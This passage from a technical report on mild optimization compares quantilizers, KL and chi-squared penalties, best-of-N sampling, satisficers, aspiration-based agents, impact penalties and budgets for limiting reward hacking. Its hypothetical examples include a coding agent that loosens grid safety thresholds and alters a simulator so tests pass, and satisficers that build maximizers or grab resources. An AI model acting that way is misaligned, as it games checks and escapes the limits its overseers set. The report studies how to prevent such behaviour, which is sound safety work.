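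In the trading example, a KL penalty with β = 0.8 gives a 2 percent chance of trading on the rumour, the same as the quantilizer. If the model's estimate of the rumour's profit rises from $2 million to $4 million, the chance under the KL penalty rises to 20 percent, and at $8 million it reaches 97 percent. Under the quantilizer it stays at 2 percent. Gans likewise finds that this kind of training can amplify errors in the reward. When the objective is uncertain or likely to change, he sees a case for leaving the original model unchanged and selecting among its answers.

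### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Such a policy raises the chance of exceeding a very high reward t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old. If the tail is heavier than exponential, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows this for a reward that originally exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The chi-squared divergence is the average under the original model of the squared ratio of new to old probabilities,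 minus 1.

| Threshold t | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

Both policies gain at least 10 in average reward, but the more extreme one has a much smaller KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could not adopt either, because its largest ratio is 10. This cap also limits its KL divergence to at most ln 10, or about 2.3, but a policy with a small KL divergence can still have enormous ratios.

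If only the errors are heavy-tailed, true utility barely changes when the KL divergence is tiny, so almost all of the extra reward is error. If the errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence does limit the average reward. If they are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

Only the positive result requires independence. Suppose errors occur only on actions with true utility between −1 and 1, and are larger than the natural variation in true utility. Nearly all the highest-scoring actions will then come from this middling range and have large errors, so true utility cannot rise much above 1 however hard the agent selects. This happens even though the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true utility.

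Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and one set was ambiguous but consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, so the KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain. They could not search every possible text, and future reward models may behave differently.

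Gao and colleagues had nonetheless found in earlier experiments that true performance falls when language models optimize a learned reward too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the learned reward's errors depend on true quality, because the features that produce a falsely high score may themselves be undesirable. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

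One remedy is to limit the reward itself, but this discards information when the true reward is also heavy-tailed, as profits from share trading are. Another is to adjust β during training so that the KL divergence stays near a target. This turns the penalty into something like a cap on KL divergence, which is the wrong quantity to cap. Kwa and colleagues argue that the agent can still increase its reward, without increasing KL divergence, by making its rare exploits more extreme.

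Heavy-tailed errors can also be a problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the average true utility of actions scoring above a threshold approaches the base average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better than imitation. The result also applies to some forms of satisficing, where an agent accepts any option that is good enough.

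### Between the KL penalty and the ratio cap

The KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio are both Rényi divergences, the first of order 1 and the second of infinite order. A quantilizer limits the second to ln(1/q). The order 2 divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. In a study of RLHF, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that limits of order above 1 keep the average reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher orders also kept the learned reward closer to the reference reward that stood in for true quality.

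A chi-squared penalty makes the ratio grow linearly with the estimate instead of exponentially. If the designer sets this penalty so that the rumour in the trading example starts at 2 percent, its chance rises to 4 percent when its estimated profit doubles, and to 8 percent when it doubles again. The limit on the average reward depends on the reward's variance under the original model, so the protection can disappear if that variance is infinite. A cap on the ratio works as long as the average error is finite.

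*SpatialThinker* (2025) gives a reason for caution about chi-squared penalties. It trained a small model to reason about the positions of objects in images, and the chi-squared penalty did worse than both a KL penalty and no penalty on several tasks, especially judging depth and distance. But both penalties used the same coefficient, 0.01. Since the two divergences have different scales, the chi-squared penalty may have done worse only because it was too strong.

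### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also use best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N draws, which happens with at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N sampling therefore has a ratio cap of N, and its average hidden cost is at most N times the base's. In the trading example, best-of-10 would spread the rumour 1.98 percent of the time, almost the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

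A large N looks safer when judged by KL divergence than by this bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for the divergence, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is accurate when N is small compared with the number of possible answers. By this formula, going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the divergence from 1.4 to 5.9, while the bound on hidden cost rises a hundredfold. The possible benefit grows as slowly as the optimizer's curse. If true quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 answers is on average only about twice as far above the mean as the best of 10. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a general limit of √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean for any method of choosing among N answers.

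Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a well-chosen N can give the best achievable result when the original model is reasonably likely to produce every answer that an ideal model would give. If N is too large, performance falls because the method increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates. They saw this on a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N and then declined.

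They also proved a limit that applies to every method. Let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence of the ideal model from the original, and let ε be the root mean square error of the reward model on the original model's answers. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ · √C · ε.

If C is 100 and ε is 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to at least 1. More computation cannot remove it, because the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on answers that the original model seldom gives.

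Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which samples answers as if the agent faced a chi-squared penalty. Pessimism here means relying on a cautious estimate of an answer's quality. Beyond a certain number of draws, the method stops pursuing higher predicted rewards, and they prove that its performance does not decline as the number of draws, N, grows. In their mathematics tests, its accuracy held up where best-of-N's fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves, in a model with normally distributed rewards, that a suitable form of pessimistic selection beats best-of-N. Both methods depend on choosing the right amount of pessimism, so both are tuned optimization. But because Huang and colleagues assume that rewards have a known maximum, their penalty also caps the ratio.

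### Where the base distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a designer would get a base distribution she can trust, and how she would estimate its average error. For routine work, she could use records of what people did. The quantilizer will never take a harmful action that is missing from the records, because that action has a base probability of zero. This kind of gap is less dangerous than the one in the data of the bettor who had never seen a large loss. But gaps still matter if an ordinary-looking action has a rare bad effect that the records do not show.

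In practice, the designer will probably train a model to imitate the records, and the quantilizer will magnify that model's mistakes. If the imitation model gives spreading a rumour a probability of 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will spread one 10 percent of the time. The cap also depends more on the agent's model if the agent itself learns the base distribution. If the imitation model wrongly predicts a single action with near certainty, the quantilizer has nothing better to choose from.

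MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects, which is the problem behind Carey's conditions. Similarly, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a divergence penalty gives near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is good enough to begin with.

### Bounds that multiply

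A quantilizer that makes many separate decisions can depart far from ordinary behaviour. Suppose human traders buy or sell a share each minute with equal probability. The chance that they sell 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 ranks selling above buying each minute, it will sell all 20 times. Each sale is only twice as likely as it was for the human traders, but the full sequence is about a million times as likely. In general, n separate decisions can make a sequence up to 1/qⁿ times as likely.

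Quantilizing each decision separately does no harm if the cost of each decision does not depend on the others, because the total cost still cannot exceed 1/q times the base's total. The danger is a cost that arises from the decisions in combination, such as a crash after heavy selling. The agent could instead quantilize once over complete 20-minute plans. With q = 0.5, the long run of sales would be at most twice as likely as among human traders. But the designer would need a base distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to estimate, and the agent could not easily respond to events along the way.

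### A setting that invites adjustment

Demski and Garrabrant describe the acceptable level of risk as a "knob" that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The trading example behaves this way. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| q | Estimated profit | Profit after hidden costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
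| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 0.002 | 2.00 | −8.00 |

Every reduction in q raises the estimated profit, which is the only figure the designer sees before a lawsuit. At q = 0.01, the agent spreads the rumour 20 percent of the time, so there is still about an even chance that three trials will pass without it doing so.

The designer can avoid tuning q by results if she sets it in advance, dividing the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour by the largest average cost she will accept. If these are 0.02 and 0.2, q is 0.1. Her estimate of the hidden cost may be wrong, but it does not depend on how good the agent's estimates look. Penalties are also vulnerable to tuning by results, since lowering β raises the apparent reward while letting the agent exploit more of the errors. So is a hard cap on money if the people in charge can raise the limit after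 a run of good results.

### Successors without the limit

An agent that only has to reach a good enough result might do so by building a maximizer and delegating the task to it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. But that depends on how often people already delegate to maximizers. If traders hand 5 percent of their orders to a program that maximizes profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so half the time.

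Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the quantilizing procedure when it modifies itself or builds another agent. The ratio cap limits how often it takes such a step but doesn't limit what the new agent does. A designer who wants the limit to last would have to enforce it from outside the agent, for example by having the trading platform draw the action at random and refuse orders from any program that bypasses the draw.

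## Other mild-optimization proposals that limit the goal, the effort or the means

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, and a new kind of task may not have one. Other proposals for mild optimization, designs that make an agent pursue its goal well but not to the extreme, can work without one. They limit what the agent aims for, what it changes along the way, how hard it searches, or the means available to it.

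Suppose a company asks an agent for 100 paperclips. The agent counts them with a sensor that sometimes misses a paperclip or counts one twice, so it can never be certain that it has made 100. Nothing limits the wire, electricity or money it may use.

| What the designer limits | Proposals | Version for the paperclip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Satisficing, bounded utility, aspirations | Stop when 100 paperclips are likely enough |
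| Side effects | Low-impact penalties | Pay for changing what else it could do |
| Effort | Limited search, early stopping | Consider only ten plans |
| Means | Fixed budgets and permissions | Use one spool of wire and ten minutes |

### Bounded goals and endless checking

The designer could bound the goal by setting utility at 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The 101st paperclip is worth nothing in itself, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will maximize the probability that 100 exist. Suppose it is 99 percent sure after its first count, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, taking it to 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent, and so on. Each recount raises expected utility a little, so if counting carries no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop. It has the same reason to buy better sensors and make thousands of spare paperclips.

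A small penalty for each recount would make the agent stop. If the penalty is a millionth of a unit of utility, the agent stops after four recounts, because a fifth would gain only 0.0000009. However, the stopping point depends on the agent's own estimate of its doubt. If its model wrongly implies that each recount removes only a tenth of the doubt, the agent will recount 66 times.

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. A satisficer with a target of 95 percent stops after the first count. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) calls this an advantage over bounded utility, which can lead an agent to count obsessively.

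An agent that only needs a good enough plan may still take extreme gambles, depending on how the designer defines "good enough". A one-in-a-million chance of a billion paperclips averages 1,000 paperclips, so an agent that accepts any plan with an expected count of at least 100 could take that gamble. If the designer caps the count at 100 before averaging, the average falls to 0.0001 of a paperclip. A commenter on Armstrong's essay made the same point with larger numbers.

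A satisficer also accepts every plan that meets its target, whether the plan makes paperclips from a spool of wire or from a city's steel. The agent's choice between such plans depends on its search order or on a tie-breaking rule that the designer has to supply.

### Whether a satisficer would build a maximizer

Armstrong argues that one of the acceptable plans is especially dangerous, because a satisficer could meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer.

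| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility meets its target. | This permits a dangerous plan but does not favour it over a safe plan that also meets the target. |
| A maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, so creating one meets any target that the satisficer could meet itself. | People may resist or punish a maximizer, which could make it less successful. |
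| For an agent that can rewrite itself, creating a maximizer may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. | The designer can forbid it, or withhold the access that it requires. |

Armstrong allows for the exception about punishment, but thinks a ban would have to be extremely well written to cover every variant. He concludes that we should otherwise assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. The comparison of expected utilities also relies on the agent's model. If the model is wrong, the maximizer may do much worse than expected, but the satisficer, judging the plan by the same model, will still approve it.

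The reply that a satisficer has no reason to prefer the dangerous plan does not always hold. Another commenter imagined a game show contestant with a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, raising her expectation to nine, which meets her target. She could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. In this game she would still act like a maximizer, because only the best strategy reaches an expected nine. Where several strategies meet the target, she could keep her original way of choosing between them.

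Armstrong later added an upper limit, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017). An agent that must keep its expected utility between two values generally can't turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because a maximizer might exceed the upper value. He does not think the design is directly useful. The agent can still become a maximizer of something else, such as a utility of 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, which brings back the endless checking.

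A satisficer can also gradually become a maximizer if its target changes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* studies an agent that chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent usually adjusts its target towards the best average payout so far, but occasionally sets it higher. In the long run it plays only the machines with the highest expected utility.

### Whether a modest goal calls for extreme means

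An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a modest goal prefers a higher chance of success, however high the chance already is. A satisficer only needs its chance to meet a target, but if that target is 99.9999 percent, ordinary means may not be enough.

The argument also assumes that success is never certain, which is hard to dispute for any agent in the real world. The sensor may be wrong, somebody may take the paperclips, or the company may switch the agent off. A designer can tell the agent to ignore doubts below some level, but that turns it into a satisficer.

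The most disputed premise is that more resources and control nearly always raise the chance of success. Researchers call power an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning that it helps with almost any final goal. One objection is that grabbing resources provokes opposition, so a modest request may be more likely to succeed. This objection is weaker when the agent is better at avoiding or overcoming opposition. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the mathematical results used to support the premise do not establish it.

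Finally, the argument assumes that the agent can get those resources and loses nothing by doing so. A designer can make this assumption false with a penalty or a budget, without settling the dispute about power.

### Aiming for a range

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators want to design goals that give an agent no incentive to go to extremes. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the agent's expected result has to fall within a given range, called its aspiration. If the range is 98 to 102 paperclips, an agent that expects 100 has no reason to recount them.

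*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the simplest version, in which the agent aims for one expected total. It first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It gives each action its own target, the reachable total closest to the current target.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
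3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range of reachable totals.

In the essay's example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. If it walks to the market, it can buy three or six. If it takes the bus, it has the same choice with probability 2/3 but otherwise arrives too late and comes home with nothing, so its expected total is between two and four. To meet its target, it could walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and stay at home otherwise. It could also take the bus and, if it arrives in time, aim for an average of 3.75, which is a quarter of the way from three to six, just as 2.5 is a quarter of the way from two to four. Multiplied by the 2/3 chance of arriving in time, that gives an average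 of 2.5.

The essay proves that the algorithm meets any reachable target if the agent's model predicts correctly, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the model is wrong. For example, if the packs hold twice as many apples as the model predicts, the robot will bring home five on average.

An agent can also meet a target on average through extreme outcomes. The essay warns that an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could do so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore allows for intermediate actions. The designer can also add safety criteria for choosing between plans, because many plans usually meet an aspiration.

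Dima and colleagues extend the method to several measures at once. One example of an aspiration is to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. The price limit applies only to expected spending, so it is not a hard cap. They also let the designer limit probabilities, such as requiring at least a 95 percent chance of 100 paperclips and at most a 1 percent chance of a fire. The agent still calculates both chances from its own model.

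### Charging for side effects

Low-impact penalties leave the goal alone and charge the agent for changing its surroundings. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but whose prospects it tracks. The agent then maximizes

R(a) − (λ/S) · Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|.

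R(a) is the reward for action a, and Q_i(a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking that action. ∅ is the action of doing nothing, S is the sum of the Q_i(∅), and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. Turner and colleagues found that, in small simulated worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made the agent behave conservatively.

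Suppose the paperclip agent's auxiliary goals are making staples, earning money and staying switched on, and its prospects for each are worth 10 if it does nothing. Using a desk machine raises the value for staples to 11, while buying a factory raises the three values to 50, 40 and 12. The do-nothing values sum to S = 30, so the penalty is 0.033λ for the machine and 2.4λ for the factory. If the factory would raise the chance of success from 99 to 99.99 percent, the agent buys it only if λ is below about 0.004. But the penalty does not stop endless checking, because a recount that leaves the agent's prospects unchanged incurs no penalty.

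This is tuned optimization, because a large enough reward outweighs any penalty. The penalty also depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent's model leaves out what a factory makes possible, the factory gets as small a penalty as the desk machine.

Dima and colleagues suggest a related safety criterion, "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If each action has only one possible result, this is the logarithm of the number of courses of events open to the agent. With ten options at each of three steps, for example, there are 1,000 courses of events, so the disordering potential is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Because any such criterion may itself be wrong, they recommend that the agent choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that score better, rather than strictly minimize the criterion.

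### Stopping before the proxy misleads

A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimizes. If the paperclip agent compares ten plans instead of a million, it is less likely to find one that exploits a fault in its sensor or its goal. The limit gives less protection if harmful plans are easy to find.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the benefit of optimization changes as it gets harder. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. As they optimized a language model's answers against a smaller reward model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in that score roughly followed

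d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This is the same shape as the approximate growth curve in Kelly betting. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and his co-authors could locate the peak because they had the large model's scores for comparison, but a designer with only the smaller model would see its score keep rising.

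Later work found similar declines in some other settings. Huang and colleagues saw one such decline when they applied best-of-N sampling to mathematics problems. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized faulty rewards in many small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments.

They explain the decline geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible policies form a many-sided solid. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both rise at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it must turn and follow that face. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may fall.

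If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, she can work out when to stop optimizing the proxy. Let φ be the angle between the current path and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward points θ further away from the path, so it might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. At that point, the proxy gain per unit of distance is sin θ times its initial value. If θ is 30 degrees, she should stop when the gain has dropped to half its initial rate. This is again max-min choice, with an ambiguity set of possible rewards instead of possible worlds.

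The rule prevented a decline in every experiment where Karwowski and colleagues applied it with a correct θ. But because it guards against the worst case, it often stopped while the true reward was still rising, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. To estimate θ, she needs independent evidence about the true reward, such as expert ratings. She also has to estimate how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which can be difficult in a large environment.

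### A theorem on capable agents and fixed goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for limiting capability. In its model, the designer specifies a fixed proxy reward for outcomes, and the agent maximizes it with exact knowledge of its environment. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests.

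Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two kinds of uninformed behaviour. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a threshold V between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

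They prove that, under their conditions, an agent can stay above the threshold only if its proxy carries at least

(1/p) · D(V‖v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome, if it tried, depends on its environment, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome, averaged over possible environments.

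The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be reachable. If only one outcome in a thousand is reachable, she has to identify about a thousand good outcomes to have one that is reachable.

If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That much data would fit in about 290 megabytes, but supplying it would take at least 2.3 billion yes-or-no judgements, too many to collect by hand. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a coding agent, because a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Nobody has measured p or v for a real system.

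The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Human preferences do not work this way, because a short rule such as "nobody gets hurt" settles the value of a huge number of outcomes at once. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. An agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running normally", which would bring 1/p close to 1. The theorem describes a real danger, but it does not show that the required information is impractical for the goals people actually have.

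Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. They consider an agent that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from uninformed behaviour, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and λ beat the best uninformed behaviour, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true results. For small λ, the gain is about λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward across those policies, so any proxy positively correlated with the true reward will do, much as a small enough bet with a positive edge makes wealth grow. The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find λ or how large the gain will be.

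### Budgets for money, time, computing and permissions

A limit on means can work even if the designer doesn't know how wrong the agent's goal or model is. Suppose the company gives the paperclip agent wire for 150 paperclips, ten minutes of machine time, no money and no network access. The agent can recount only until its time runs out, and it cannot buy a factory. If it creates a maximizer, the new agent has the same wire and ten minutes, provided the limits apply to the machine and not just to the original program.

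The budget matters most when the sensor fails in a way the agent's model does not allow for. If the display has only two digits and sticks at 99, a satisficer that trusts it will keep making paperclips until it runs out of wire. The budget limits the company to at most 150 paperclips.

Each resource needs its own limit. An agent without money can still email suppliers to ask for free samples, unless it is also barred from sending email. Limits on computing power become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms let an agent do more with the same computing power. The designer also has to know roughly what the task requires. If a tenth of the wire goes to waste, an agent with wire for 105 paperclips will make only about 94, however good its model is.

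A budget limits how much an agent can use but does not determine whether it stops sooner. With a working sensor, an agent that maximizes paperclips will use all the wire, while a satisficer will stop soon after making 100 and leave most of the rest unused.

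## Caps or penalties when the designer cannot check the agent's model

A company that wants its paperclip agent to use less wire can limit it to one spool or charge it for every metre. The two methods give the same result if the company knows exactly how much the agent gains from each metre, because it can then set a charge at which the agent uses one spool. The results differ when the company has to choose the limit or the charge without knowing what the agent's model will lead it to do.

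### Every cap has a matching penalty

Suppose an investor hires an agent to buy the asset from the Kelly example, with an edge μ of 5 percent a year and a variance σ² of 0.04. With no limit, the agent stakes the full Kelly amount, μ/σ², or 125 percent of wealth. If the investor charges it λ for each dollar staked, it stakes (μ − λ)/σ². To hold it to L = 50 percent of wealth, she can impose a cap or set the charge at

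λ = μ − σ²L = 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.03,

which is 3 cents per dollar. The table shows what happens if she fixes the cap or the charge and the agent's estimate of the edge then changes.

| Agent's estimated edge | No limit | Cap of 50% | Charge of 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 3% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 125% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 250% | 50% | 175% |

The charge blocks small opportunities and lets the agent borrow heavily for large ones, while the cap allows small opportunities and prevents heavy borrowing for large ones. If the 10 percent estimate is right, the charge performs much better than the cap. If the true edge is still 5 percent, the 175 percent stake taken under the charge achieves 84 percent of the best possible growth, and the cap achieves 64 percent. If the true edge is 2 percent, the 175 percent stake loses wealth over time.

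A charge can match a cap only if the agent also gets diminishing returns from staking more. An agent that maximizes expected wealth values every extra dollar staked equally, so no charge would make it choose to stake 50 percent. It stakes all it can when the charge is below its estimated edge and nothing when the charge is above it.

Economists worked out the equivalence for pollution. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing pollution in 1920, John Dales proposed tradable permits in 1968, and David Montgomery proved in 1972 that a tax and a fixed total of permits can have identical effects (Weitzman 2018, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*). This work assumed that the government knew the costs of cutting pollution.

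### Prices versus quantities

Weitzman (1974) dropped that assumption in *Prices vs. Quantities*. In his model, only the producer knows its costs. The planner either orders the producer to make a fixed quantity or offers a fixed price and lets the producer choose how much to make.

Let x be output above the planned quantity. The extra output brings benefits of mx + B″x²/2 and costs of (m + a)x + C″x²/2. At the planned quantity, m is both the marginal benefit and the expected marginal cost. Each extra unit is worth no more than the last, so B″ is zero or negative, and each costs more to make, so C″ is positive. The planner does not know a, which has mean zero and variance σ².

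Under an order, x is zero. Under a price of m, the producer expands until its marginal cost, m + a + C″x, equals m, so x = −a/C″. The net gain from x is −ax + (B″ − C″)x²/2. Putting in the producer's choice and averaging over a gives the advantage of the price over the order,

σ²(B″ + C″)/2C″².

With σ = 1, C″ = 1 and B″ = −3, the price's advantage over the order is −1, so the order is better. With B″ = −0.5, the advantage is +0.25, so the price is better. In both cases the price saves 0.5 in costs, because the producer makes more when production is cheap and less when it is expensive. But this variation in output reduces benefits by 1.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

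For an agent, the product is a cut in exposure, the benefit is the harm avoided, and the cost is the lost profit. A penalty is therefore better when harm rises roughly in proportion to exposure, while a fixed limit is better when each added unit of exposure does more harm than the last, as happens near the point where losses would bankrupt the owner.

Uncertainty about the harm affects both methods equally, so it does not appear in the formula. But it matters if the most profitable exposure also tends to be the most harmful. Weitzman shows that a covariance of v between marginal costs and marginal benefits lowers the price's advantage by v/C″. In the second case above, a covariance of 0.25 is enough to cancel that advantage. The trader's false rumour is an extreme example, because the action with the highest estimated profit also had the largest hidden cost.

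Weitzman noticed that prices look like "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often" than quantities. If the cost curve is nearly straight, a small error in setting the price causes a large change in output. With B″ still at −0.5, lowering C″ from 1 to 0.1 changes the advantage of prices from +0.25 to −20. Prices can have a comparably large advantage only if the benefit and cost curves are both nearly straight and the cost curve still bends more. A planner who is unsure how sharply the curves bend therefore has a reason to prefer quantities, even if her best guess slightly favours prices.

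Hill compares carbon taxes and permits by their worst case, assuming only upper and lower bounds on the cost of cutting emissions. By this measure, the best permit total is never worse than the best tax. The permit total's worst case is the highest possible cost curve, and the tax does no better on that curve. But costs might follow the highest curve up to the planned cut and then barely rise, and a tax would then make firms cut far more than the benefits justify. If nobody can rule out such a curve, permits are strictly better.

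This reverses the usual advice on climate change. A few years of emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each ton cut brings nearly the same benefit, and Weitzman's formula strongly favours a tax. Where the evidence supports some probabilities, Hill derives a comparison with one term for measurable risk and another for uncertainty without probabilities. The tax can still be the better choice if the term for measurable risk is large enough.

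### When the agent's private information is partly wrong

Weitzman's producer knows its own costs, or at least learns them by trial and error, but an agent with a faulty model acts on a figure that is partly wrong. This report extends the formula to such an agent with a new derivation.

Suppose the agent believes that its marginal cost differs from the expected one by s + n. The part s is real information, with variance i, and n is error, with variance e and no relation to s. Under a price, the agent chooses x = −(s + n)/C″, but the true net gain is −sx + (B″ − C″)x²/2. The average advantage of the price over the order becomes

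[B″(i + e) + C″(i − e)]/2C″².

With no error, this is Weitzman's formula. With C″ = 1, B″ = −0.5 and a total variance of 1, the advantage falls from +0.25 to zero when a quarter of the variance is error, and to −0.25 when half of it is. The penalty wins only if

i/e > (C″ − B″)/(C″ + B″),

which is 3 in this case. If harm is exactly proportional to exposure, information only has to exceed error. If harm curves as sharply as profits, even perfect information does not make the penalty better.

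The loss comes from the agent's overconfidence, not from noise itself. An agent that knew how noisy its signal was would multiply it by i/(i + e) before acting. Weitzman's original formula would then apply, with i²/(i + e) in place of σ². At i = e = 0.5, the penalty would have an advantage of 0.06 instead of a disadvantage of 0.25. A designer who cannot check whether the agent makes this correction does not know which figure applies.

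She might try to improve the penalty by making the charge at each level of exposure equal to the marginal harm. With a producer that knows its costs, this gives the best possible result. With a partly mistaken agent, its advantage over a fixed order is

(i − e)/2(C″ − B″),

so it is worse than the order whenever error exceeds information. To allow for the error, the designer has to make the charge rise faster than the harm does. In the example with i = e, harm rises by 0.5 per unit and the best charge rises by 2. As the error grows, the best charge becomes steeper, until it amounts to a fixed quantity. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, also find that the best price schedule is steeper when the regulator is less certain of total costs, though their firms know their own costs.

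The people who set the limits can also be wrong. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, study permits that firms can save for later years, so today's permit price responds to expected changes in policy. This response helps if the changes reflect new evidence and does harm if they reflect political noise, so the choice between permits and a tax depends on the relative variance of the evidence and the noise.

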